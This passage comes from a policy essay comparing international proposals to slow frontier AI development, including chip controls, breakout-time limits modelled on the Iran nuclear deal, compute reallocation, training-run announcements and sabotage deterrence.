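A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and spend that year surrendering or disabling its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Miotti and Wasil's treaty, by contrast, would let a departing country keep buying chips during the notice period. The stricter rule works only if the departing country cooperates, and a country that had decided to build superintelligence would have little reason to do so.

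MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all of this at once. In its example of a gradual approach, the two powers first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each starts to track the chips on its own territory. Next they open secure channels between senior officials, tell each other about their most powerful systems and give notice of large training runs. They negotiate binding limits and jointly test inspection methods only after these steps. The emergency mechanism that Washington and Beijing discussed in 2026 resembles the channels in the second stage. A gradual approach is easier to agree on, but it leaves more time for the number of chips to grow and for a state to hide some of them.

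### What the treaty would cost

MIRI accepts that its treaty would sacrifice useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Inspections might leak commercial or military secrets. Intelligence agencies also own large computers, and the draft would allow lighter inspections at sensitive sites, which other members might see as unfair. MIRI calls restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but considers these necessary.

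The treaty would also give governments powers they could abuse. They would know where the chips were, what people trained on them and where AI researchers worked. MIRI replies that the present course is more dangerous for freedom, because a private company might build a superintelligence that between one and ten people controlled. Legal safeguards could limit the abuse of inspection powers, whereas there might be no way to restrain those few people. But this comparison persuades only those who think superintelligence may arrive fairly soon, since others would be accepting certain surveillance for a speculative benefit.

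The whole case depends on a similar judgement about risk. MIRI argues that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify the treaty, since governments already take strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people. It also wants the halt to be able to last for decades, because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe.

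Some critics agree about the danger but would rather slow development than stop it. They fear that a 30-year halt would end in a sudden burst of progress, and they see no clear plan for lifting it. The draft does list possible conditions for lifting the halt, including years of proven success in keeping AI systems under control, but leaves the details to later negotiation.

### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

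States could control chips without banning training. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to states that accept international safeguards. An International AI Agency would set standards for frontier AI, such as risk assessments before large runs and protection against theft. Only states that met the standards could import advanced chips in large numbers.

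The agreement could begin with very few members, because companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main steps in making advanced chips. Several steps each depend on a single company, whereas every item on the international list of dual-use nuclear goods has at least six manufacturers. Belfield would start with a registry of chips, which could work with reports from only six companies, and then add random audits. Later chips could contain features that confirm their location, prevent their owners from connecting them into large clusters or allow them to be switched off remotely. Members would not withhold chips from states that rejected the agency's standards until the last phase.

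Belfield's scheme would be much less restrictive than MIRI's treaty. A company in a certified country could train a model of any size if its regulator accepted the risk, and research would stay unrestricted. Belfield concedes that the scheme might encourage excluded states to smuggle chips, make their own or find methods that need fewer of them. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent a system that allowed some countries to have advanced chips but not others.

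China is the larger difficulty. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, though China could still gain access to chips by accepting the standards. Until it did, it could train whatever its own chips allowed, and the members would have no right to inspect it. MIRI regards a deal without China as inadequate because it estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

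The two proposals also disagree about old chips. Belfield argues that states cannot usefully stockpile advanced chips, since new generations make them obsolete within years or even months. The threat to cut off supplies therefore works against a country trying to keep up with the frontier. But under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a cheater does not need to keep up, because a thousand H100s from 2023 could complete a forbidden run in 12 days, even if other countries had since bought better chips.

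## Limits set by breakout time, and the Iran nuclear precedent

A forbidden training run that lasts only 12 days would end before most governments could agree on a response. Negotiators could start from the warning time governments want, then choose limits on chips, models and research that would provide it. The 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme was negotiated this way, and some supporters of an AI pause want to copy it.

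### Working backwards from warning time

Under this approach, breakout time must be longer than the time the other parties need to detect a violation, decide on a response and carry it out. Suppose inspectors would take two months to notice a violation, governments would argue about the evidence for three, and the response would take another four, for a total of nine months. A breakout time of one year would leave three months to spare, but with a breakout time of six months the violator would finish three months before the response was complete.

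Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, writes the rule as an inequality. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines two rival countries that have both paused AI development, one slightly ahead of the other. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader keeps its lead only if:

time to detect + time to restart < time the follower needs to catch up

The response here is to resume development, which a country with idle data centres could do quickly. Forcing the violator to stop, by imposing sanctions or disabling its data centres, might take much longer. So the breakout time an agreement needs depends on how its members plan to respond to cheating.

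### The limits in the Iran deal

Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a nuclear explosion. Power plants usually need 3 to 5 percent and weapons about 90 percent. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas at high speed, and the same machines can make power plant fuel or bomb material.

Iran agreed to the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia and China. American negotiators had instructions to lengthen breakout time to one year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to a former US nuclear security official in Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). The table shows how they did it. Its figures come from Defense One and from *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) and *Understanding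 Breakout Calculations*, both by the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group.

| | Before the deal | Under the deal | Duration of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104 of the oldest type, with 5,060 enriching | 10 years |
| Enriched uranium | About 12,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Highest enrichment | Nearly 20% | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Estimated breakout time (to material for one bomb) | 2 to 3 months | About 12 months | |

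The former official compares these limits to sliders. Negotiators could have allowed Iran more uranium in exchange for fewer centrifuges and kept breakout time the same. The deal also blocked Iran's access to plutonium, the other material used in bombs. Iran agreed to redesign an unfinished reactor so that it would make little plutonium, and to send the used fuel abroad.

### The arithmetic behind one year

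Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The work depends on the amounts of starting material, product and waste, and on how much uranium-235 each contains:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and starting material, and p, w and f are their shares of uranium-235. Enriching natural uranium to produce one kilogram at 90 percent uranium-235 takes about 193 SWU if the waste contains 0.3 percent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, assumes that a first bomb needs 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 27.8 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. Iran's oldest centrifuge, the IR-1, does roughly 1 SWU a year. The permitted 300 kilograms of uranium gas contained about 203 kilograms of uranium, and enriching each kilogram of that uranium had already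 taken about 4.66 SWU.

27.8 × 193 ≈ 5,360 SWU for one bomb

203 × 4.66 ≈ 950 SWU already done

(5,360 − 950) ÷ 5,060 SWU a year ≈ 0.87 years, or ten and a half months

Iran would also have needed time to rearrange its centrifuges and replace any that broke, which brings the total closer to a year. The blog post *Coming Up Short* assumes that Iran would have added more centrifuges during the breakout and estimates about nine months. The Washington Institute, a think tank on the Middle East, cites a rule of thumb that 5,000 centrifuges of the Pakistani design on which the IR-1 is based could complete a breakout in around six months. That would require about 2 SWU a year from each centrifuge, twice what Iran's centrifuges produced.

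The calculation also shows why the deal restricted better centrifuges. According to the Washington Institute, two of Iran's newer models produce an estimated 3 to 5 SWU a year per centrifuge. With 5,060 of those, Iran's breakout time would have been 2 to 3.5 months.

The permitted level of enrichment matters even more, because most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the beginning. The next table applies the same formula to different starting materials, assuming that Iran has enough of each for one bomb and loses no time rearranging its centrifuges.

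| Starting material | Share of the work already done | Time left with 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0% | 13 months |
| 3.67% enriched | 64% | 4.5 months |
| 20% enriched | 90% | 5 weeks |
| 60% enriched | 98% | 9 days |

If the deal had limited only enrichment, Iran could therefore have stockpiled enough 3.67 percent uranium to be less than five months from a bomb. The 300-kilogram limit kept its stockpile to about a quarter of the amount it would have needed for one.

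### After the American withdrawal

Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for another year. In January 2019 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, still put breakout time at about a year. Iran started to exceed the limits in May 2019. By June 2020 it had more than 1,000 kilograms of enriched uranium, and estimates of its breakout time had fallen to between three and six months.

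Iran raised its enrichment level to 20 percent in January 2021, as the Arms Control Association recorded, and to 60 percent that April. In July 2024 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks.

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. The IAEA estimated that just before the attacks Iran had about 440 kilograms of 60 percent enriched uranium, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Iran then kept inspectors away from the damaged sites, and the agency could no longer confirm where the material was. Britain, France and Germany initiated the return of United Nations sanctions, which took effect in September 2025 and ended what remained of the deal.

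A wider war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes, according to the newsletter X-Risk Weekly. Trump agreed to a two-week ceasefire in April (Suderman, *Ceasefire*, 2026). In May the United States and Iran reportedly reached a framework peace agreement, under which Washington would release billions of dollars in Iranian assets (X-Risk Daily, *US reportedly unfreezes billions in Iranian assets as part of peace deal*, 2026, citing the Financial Times). But on 1 June American aircraft again struck radar and drone control sites in Iran.

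The limits worked as intended while both sides kept to the deal. It failed because the United States, which was not subject to the nuclear limits, left it. Six years then passed between Iran's first breaches and the bombing, which gave the other governments far more than a year to respond. They spent much of that time trying to negotiate a replacement, but failed.

The limits would have loosened even if every party had stayed in the deal. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2016), Iran planned to expand centrifuge manufacturing after the deal's eighth year and apparently faced no restrictions on deploying two advanced models after the thirteenth. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* treats a breakout time of about four weeks as equivalent to nuclear weapons capability, and considers when Iran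 might reach that point without violating the deal.

### What the one-year estimate left out

The estimate assumed that Iran would use its declared centrifuges and uranium, which inspectors were watching. American intelligence agencies thought Iran was more likely to build a bomb at secret sites, a scenario that the Arms Control Association calls a "sneak-out". Western governments had already revealed in 2009 that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow.

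A secret plant would probably take much longer to produce a bomb, since Iran would have to build it and supply it without using declared material. But other countries get no warning until they discover the plant. If they find a three-year project two months before it finishes, they have two months to respond, however long the official breakout time is. To address this danger, the deal allowed the IAEA to request access to suspicious sites and provided for its monitoring of Iran's centrifuge programme to continue through the twentieth year.

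The estimate was pessimistic in other ways. It covered only the time needed to produce the uranium, and former American officials have said that building the weapon could take about another year. A leaked Israeli assessment in 2020 estimated that Iran was six months from having the material and two years from having a bomb. The Arms Control Association doubts that a country would risk war for a single untested bomb, and preparing several would take more uranium and time.

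Breakout time measures what a country could do, but it is weak evidence of what the country intends. Iran's fell from a year to a few months in 2019 and 2020, yet American intelligence agencies saw no sign that it had decided to build a weapon. Focusing on breakout time can also encourage an attack, because a short one seems to leave no time for diplomacy. The Arms Control Association warned in 2020 that military action would only delay Iran's programme and might persuade its leaders that they needed a bomb.

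### Missile defences and slow-building radars

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 gave each side warning time by restricting the part of a missile defense that took longest to build. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territories against missiles, and each could keep only two defended sites, later reduced to one. Either country could have mass-produced interceptor missiles fairly quickly, but the large radars needed to track incoming warheads took years to build, and satellites could photograph the construction. The treaty therefore limited the power and location of these radars. New early-warning radars had to be on the country's edge and face outwards, which made them less useful for defending the interior.

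In 1983 American satellites detected a large radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviet government denied any violation until 1989, when it admitted one, and it later dismantled the unfinished radar. Construction was so slow that the two governments could argue for six years without the radar ever coming into use.

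The ABM Treaty gave less protection against a member that wanted to leave. The United States withdrew in 2002 after giving six months' notice, far less time than it takes to build a large radar. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites controversial uses of the withdrawal clauses in the ABM Treaty and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and proposes omitting such a clause from an AI agreement if no state of concern remains outside it.

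For AI, the equivalent of the large radar is a factory for advanced chips, with its lithography machines. A country starting from nothing would need many years to build one, and foreign suppliers would notice the orders. But that delay would do little to slow a country that already has enough chips for a forbidden run.

### A breakout target for AI

In September 2026 one advocate of a pause proposed applying the Iran method to AI. The forbidden result would be AI that can improve itself without human help, or that lets individuals carry out attacks with biological weapons. Negotiators would choose limits that kept even a skilled, well-funded team at least two to three years away from either.

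The target breakout time is longer than Iran's because nobody can estimate AI progress as precisely as uranium enrichment. If negotiators aimed for three years and were badly wrong, the real breakout time might be one year, which would still give governments a chance to act. The same proportional error with a one-year target might leave them only four months.

Under the proposal, limits on models and chips could be traded off against each other, like the limits in the Iran deal. Governments could permit a more capable model if they also reduced the number of chips that any one organisation could hold, or they could go back to an older model and allow more chips. Both arrangements might give the same breakout time, although nobody has measured how large a cut in chips would offset a given increase in model capability.

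Some existing models might have to be deleted. At the pace of development in September 2026, the proposal's author expected self-improving AI within one or two years, so freezing development at that point would not meet the target. The author would delete the weights of the most capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, so that a violator would have to start from a weaker model.

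Open-weight models limit how much deletion can achieve, because anyone may have a copy. The author estimates that the best of them are six to eight months behind the leading closed models. Deleting the closed models would set a violator back by about that much at most. Adding this delay to the author's one or two years gives a breakout time of 18 to 32 months. Part of that range still falls short of two years, so governments would have to restrict chips as well.

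The limits would also tighten when circumstances changed. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the overseeing authority could order the deletion of another model. If someone published the weights of a model above the permitted level, the authority could reduce the number of chips each organisation may own. The Iran deal had no such mechanism, and over time its limits would only have loosened. Each tightening would take away something companies and governments had been using legally, so they would have strong reasons to dispute the evidence used to justify it.

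### How far the comparison with uranium holds

The strongest similarity is that making weapons-grade uranium and making advanced AI chips both require rare equipment that governments can track. Belfield points out that the AI supply chain is narrower. ASML depends on a single German company, Zeiss, for the optics in its most advanced lithography machines. ASML sells a few dozen of these machines a year, at $200 million or more each, so a secret purchase would be hard to arrange.

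The September proposal identifies the rate of progress as a difference between AI development and uranium enrichment. AI models help researchers build their successors, so each step towards the dangerous endpoint may be faster than the one before, whereas enriched uranium does not help to enrich more uranium. But enrichment also speeds up as it approaches weapons grade, since going from natural uranium to 20 percent takes nine-tenths of the work. Governments restricting either technology have to set the limit well short of the result they want to prevent, because the last steps are the quickest.

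A bigger difference between the two technologies is that the work remaining is easier to measure for a nuclear weapon than for self-improving AI. An inspector can weigh uranium, test its enrichment and use a formula to calculate how much more work is needed. Nobody has a formula for the computation needed to reach self-improving AI, so two governments could agree on every fact about a data centre and still disagree about whether its owner was three months or three years away.

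Removing the material is also harder with AI. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia in 2015, and inspectors could weigh what remained. A model with a trillion weights fits on an ordinary hard drive if each weight takes up one byte. Inspectors could watch a company delete its copy without knowing whether another existed.

A finished model also needs much less further work than a stock of weapons-grade uranium. Iran would still have had to build a bomb and fit it to a missile, an extra year of work that the breakout estimate left out. An AI company can run a new model on its existing chips as soon as training ends, although turning the model's abilities into military power would take longer. Governments negotiating an AI agreement should not count on a similar extra year.

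The parties would also differ. In the Iran deal, much stronger states negotiated restrictions on one country that had no nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would restrict the United States and China, which both have large numbers of chips. The proposal's author expects China to be easier to deal with than Iran because its relations with Washington have historically been less hostile. However, China is also far harder to pressure. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* accepts nuclear arms control as a model for declared thresholds, verification and crisis channels, but questions whether it could be used to enforce an AI agreement.

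### Breakout time shrinks as chips accumulate

A breakout time that is long enough at first may later become too short. In Gan's model, a pause in training would give less protection if countries kept buying chips. The follower starts six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated on the first day of the pause. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower has been learning from the leader's advances and has less to copy as it gets closer.

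Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months during the pause. If the follower waits a year before cheating, it needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.7, even though neither country's best model has improved. Inspectors who took ten months to discover a violation would be quick enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

Shorter breakout times require more intensive monitoring, which costs money. Gan assigns values to survival, strategic control and the cost of inspections, then calculates how long each country would gain more from the agreement than it spent on monitoring. That period is 18.9 months in the main example. It falls to 10.9 months if the leader takes two months to restart development. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months.

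These dates depend heavily on the assumptions, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. But in the main example, the leader still wins the race to AI that surpasses top human experts once the scheduled pause ends, even if the follower cheats from the first day and nobody responds. A government that cared only about who got there first would have less reason to fear this kind of breakout.

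The follower's catch-up time shrinks during the pause because more chips do the same work faster. If its research capacity stayed constant, its catch-up time would too. To meet a breakout target, governments would therefore have to limit the growth in chips or keep reducing what else they permitted. The production limits in MIRI's draft treaty serve this purpose.

### Keeping chips or dismantling them

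*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, applies the term "breakout" to building a secret data centre, producing the chips to fill it, and training a model. Breakout can start from different points, and a country that already has chips can skip the slowest stages.

Barnett and Scher list the length of those stages among the questions researchers still need to answer. They ask how long China or North Korea would take to produce a chip comparable to the H100, starting from different levels of industrial development. Nobody has settled whether chips from older factories would perform slightly worse or five times worse. It is also unclear how fast a company such as TSMC could expand if a government offered it a trillion-dollar contract.

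MIRI acknowledges that its draft treaty may leave breakout time too short, because the treaty lets countries keep their chips. If states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, MIRI thinks a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed, and the work would be conspicuous. That estimate assumes algorithms don't improve enough to make large numbers of advanced chips unnecessary.

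MIRI nevertheless prefers inspection to dismantling, and its draft is meant to shorten the time needed for detection and response instead of making breakout as slow as possible. Gathering the chips into declared sites would make them easier to disable, and governments that knew this might be discouraged from attempting a breakout. But the plan requires other states to act within weeks or months, and against the United States or China that could mean attacking data centres in a nuclear-armed country.

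Dismantling would give governments more time to avoid that choice, if no country secretly kept enough chips for a forbidden run after its rivals gave up theirs.

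## The case for other approaches: moving computing power, exchanging warnings, deterrence or no limits

Governments have alternatives to a treaty that caps FLOP. A government could slow AI development by making companies use fewer of their chips for research and more to serve customers, without forbidding any particular training run. States could also agree to announce large runs in advance, threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects, or set no limits at all.

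### Moving computing power away from research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. The limit covers experiments, data generation, training, and the company's own use of AI models for those purposes. It also covers work for customers if the company later trains on the results.

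| Use of computing | Without a limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training that make AI more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that later feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Detecting misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The share of the company's computing power that counts towards the limit falls from 66 to 20 percent. The company could keep earning money, because it would have more than twice as much computing power for customers as before. Existing models might become cheaper, and new ones might arrive more slowly.

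The limit would also slow research on algorithms, which a training cap does not restrict. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that if governments delayed only training runs, methods would accumulate and China could steal them. *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also prefers a hard cap on companies' research computing to six-month pauses in training or bans on new data centres.

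Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that a pause would be a blunder because development would later resume from a worse position. With "pacing", governments could instead speed development up or slow it down as they became more or less confident about security. But he complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice.

Dean and Larsen try to answer that with a detailed procedure. Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, recording who started it, which chips it used and what model, code or data it involved. The company would convert the totals into H100-equivalents and sort the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand, by whether they improve capabilities. A job that helped both safety and capabilities would count towards the limit. About every two weeks, the company would publish the share of computing power in each category, an estimate of the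 error and any discrepancies that its auditor could not resolve.

The company would also describe perhaps 30 of the projects that it had classed as not improving capabilities. It would choose them at random, with larger projects more likely to come up. Suppose a tenth of the computing in this class really went to capability research. The chance of the sample including at least one such project would be:

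1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96 percent

Readers would still have to recognise the project from the company's own description, so outside auditors would also verify the figures. Dean and Larsen want to make companies legally liable for false reports, for example by including the figures in their financial disclosures.

Dean and Larsen concede that this basic procedure would not be robust enough once companies had strong reasons to cheat. A company might misclassify its research or do it on chips that the auditors did not know about. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. If this means 6 percent of all the company's computing, a company that reported using 20 percent for capability research might be using 26 percent. For a company as large as OpenAI was at the end of 2025, the difference would be about 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to repeat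 GPT-4's training run in nine days. An error of that size is tolerable in a rule about the overall pace of research, but too large for enforcing a cap as low as MIRI's.

A determined state could break out of this arrangement very quickly, because its companies would still have their chips and researchers and could move the chips from customers back to research almost at once. Even the permitted share would allow a large training run. At the efficiency assumed for GPT-4, a fifth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would reach 10^27 FLOP, the limit in Aguirre's proposal, in about four and a half months.

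A fixed share also restricts less as companies buy more chips. If a company cut the share of its chips used for capabilities work from 66 to 20 percent but grew its total fourfold a year, as OpenAI roughly has recently, it would be using as many chips for that work as before after about ten months. That would still be less than a third of what it would have used without the limit. AI Futures Project also points out that a constant share gains most of its extra time while AI is less capable. Extra time would be more valuable later, when AI systems were more dangerous but could also help more with safety research.

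In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean treat the limit as a way to gain time. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking control, and that governments should use it to set up something more durable. Their suggestions include MIRI's agreement and Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, Plan A would eventually let either country halt the chips in registered data centres.

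AI Futures Project's proposal of August 2026 relies more on making research public. Companies would use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, and would publish nearly all the code and results from the safety work. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its competitors, so auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research. But companies might keep their best methods out of the published work, which could make the safety research less relevant to their real models.

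### Delays and thresholds for automated research

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bars any model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days after training, except on safety, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) rates limits on computing power for research as about as good as such delays, or slightly better. It describes combining the two as ideal, because the limit slows progress immediately while the delay has longer-term benefits.

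Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, wrote *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* with colleagues. The paper recommends preparing for reallocation but not starting it yet. It proposes specifying in advance how much automation of AI research would pose severe risks. Companies that crossed that threshold would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

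Fist and Khan are not sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm, partly because governments might regulate badly. So they look for measures that would have few drawbacks or be useful anyway if automated research turned out to be harmless. Under their proposals, companies would publish more about how far AI has automated their work, and Congress would require them to disclose how they manage the risks. Governments would also develop verification technology so that countries that distrust each other could make an agreement later.

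How long governments can take to prepare depends on how fast AI is taking over its own development. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the dispute. The writer Ramez Naam argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of research and that each further improvement will take more resources. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, guesses that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, perhaps 80 percent. Outsiders cannot fully check that estimate because METR used private company data.

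If METR is right, waiting for a threshold is risky. Fist and colleagues themselves say that automated research could speed up progress with little warning, and a state determined to get ahead could do as much of this research as it liked until it reached the threshold. Better disclosure is meant to reveal the danger in time. That might work for American companies, but an American law would not require Chinese companies to disclose anything.

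### Announcing large training runs

States could let each other train any model, provided they announced it first. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement between the United States and China that would forbid training runs above a certain size unless the country declared them in advance and allowed monitoring. Writing in War on the Rocks, he calls warning "a weaker bargain than a capability cap". The two governments might accept a warning agreement more readily than a cap, because neither would have to give up a model it wanted.

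Each government would be less likely to be surprised by a rival's breakthrough, or to start an emergency programme because it wrongly suspected one. States would also have less reason to cheat than under a cap, because a state that broke the rule would gain secrecy but not a type of model that everyone else had agreed not to build.

Nuclear powers already exchange warnings of this kind. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, so that nobody would mistake a test for an attack. The agreement did not limit the number of launches. New START, the last treaty to cap US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. In *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, Albertson (2026) recommends that the next nuclear treaty between the two countries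 focus on inspections and information sharing instead of numerical limits.

Announcements would not make inspection much easier, though. In Daley's example, AI companies, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters would keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A joint body would compare the records with lists of chips and ask for access when it found a discrepancy. Inspectors would still have to find undeclared runs and work out whether each was above the threshold, as under a training cap.

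Daley draws his warnings from the history of arms control. A country has to reveal enough to show that it is complying, but an enemy could use the same information against it. He takes this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is so rare. The problem is hardest to solve when permitted and forbidden work take place in the same building. Missile silos are large, fixed and single-purpose, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who checks it may learn valuable trade secrets.

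An AI data centre is as conspicuous as a missile silo, but the same chips might serve a chatbot company in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon. To check the size of a training run, an inspector might look at how the chips are connected and how busy they are. That could also reveal how fast the country can mobilise its chips in a crisis and which sites do military work.

AI can help inspectors detect a hidden run, but it can also extract secrets from data that seemed harmless. A series of simple compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could combine them with satellite images or hiring records to work out the laboratory's schedule. A government also has to consider what a rival might learn by analyzing stored reports with the AI available five years later.

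Daley argues that inspection systems should separate evidence of compliance from all other information and let the inspected country check what they collected. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state. The more information the system hides, the more doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections.

Under this agreement, a state determined to build superintelligence could do so openly. Its rival would know about the final run but have no right to stop it. If the run took three months, the rival would have the notice period plus those three months to start its own run, negotiate or threaten. A state could also prepare everything first and announce the run at the last permitted moment.

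Daley argues that warning would be enough when neither government expects a small lead to become permanent. If a lead in AI might be decisive, the country in front has little reason to warn its rival, and Daley doubts that it would join an exchange of warnings.

### Deterrence through the threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, considers a world in which a lead in AI is decisive. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would stand by while a rival approached superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if the project succeeded, and everyone would be in danger if the developers lost control of it. Other states would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it finished.

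Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. States would first spy on each other's AI projects. If a project looked threatening, they could secretly disrupt its training runs with cyberattacks, then attack its power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre. Each state would know that a bid for superintelligence was likely to fail, so it might not attempt one.

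Deterrence doesn't require a treaty or trust. States would not have to agree on a FLOP limit or let inspectors into their laboratories, and they can already carry out most of the threats. They could also act faster than the members of an agreement, who might spend months arguing about the evidence. A state could have time to launch a cyberattack even if the breakout time were too short for sanctions to work.

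Barnett and Scher of MIRI have studied a similar situation, which they call "Threat of Sabotage". They think it would remain stable only if states could see each other's projects clearly and disrupt them easily. Both conditions probably hold while frontier training requires many thousands of chips, but better algorithms could change that. Laboratories would also need enough security to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but not so much that foreign governments couldn't get in.

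Barnett and Scher rate the danger of misuse in this situation as low, of losing control of AI as medium, and of war as high. They rate the danger of war as low under the international halt that MIRI favours. Nuclear deterrence concerns an attack that everyone would recognise, but with AI a government would have to decide which training run went too far, probably from incomplete intelligence. Its rival might regard the same run as routine.

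Sabotage may also cause only a delay. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. AI developers save copies of a model throughout training, so after a cyberattack they could often restart from a recent copy. A missile would do more lasting damage to the chips, but it could not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere.

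A determined state could use this time to protect itself by putting data centres underground, spreading a training run over many sites or keeping the project secret. If it had nuclear weapons, it could also threaten to retaliate, and its rivals would have to decide whether it was bluffing.

Supporters of MAIM propose to make such protection less attractive. States would announce in advance what would provoke them and how they would respond, and would build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would deliberately leave important AI facilities vulnerable, perhaps with off-switches that rivals controlled jointly. But a state that accepted a foreign off-switch would be joining an agreement with much the same verification problems as a training cap. Barnett and Scher suggest studying how a standoff might develop into an agreement.

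### No limits

Many opponents of limits think the greatest danger is that China will build the most powerful AI first. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "really, every month counts". If an American pause used up that lead, an authoritarian government might get the most powerful technology in history. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) also say that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. But a country can build more data centres and still limit what companies train in them.

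Limits would delay benefits as well. Vice President J.D. Vance told an international AI summit in Paris in 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, treats the speech as a turning point in the administration's policy. After the calls for pacing in 2026, ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed Sacks's response, including whether product liability would be enough to control AI companies and what cancer cures might be lost to an 18-month pause.

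The argument about China is weaker if Chinese progress depends on American progress. Chinese companies train on the output of American models, copy methods that others have already shown to work, and smuggle in American chips. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American computing or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

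The United States also has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. If both countries used 66 percent of their computing power for capability research and the United States then cut its share to 20 percent, as in Dean and Larsen's example, it would still have about five times as much as China for that research. This comparison leaves out differences in talent and efficiency, but it suggests that a slower American industry would not automatically fall behind.

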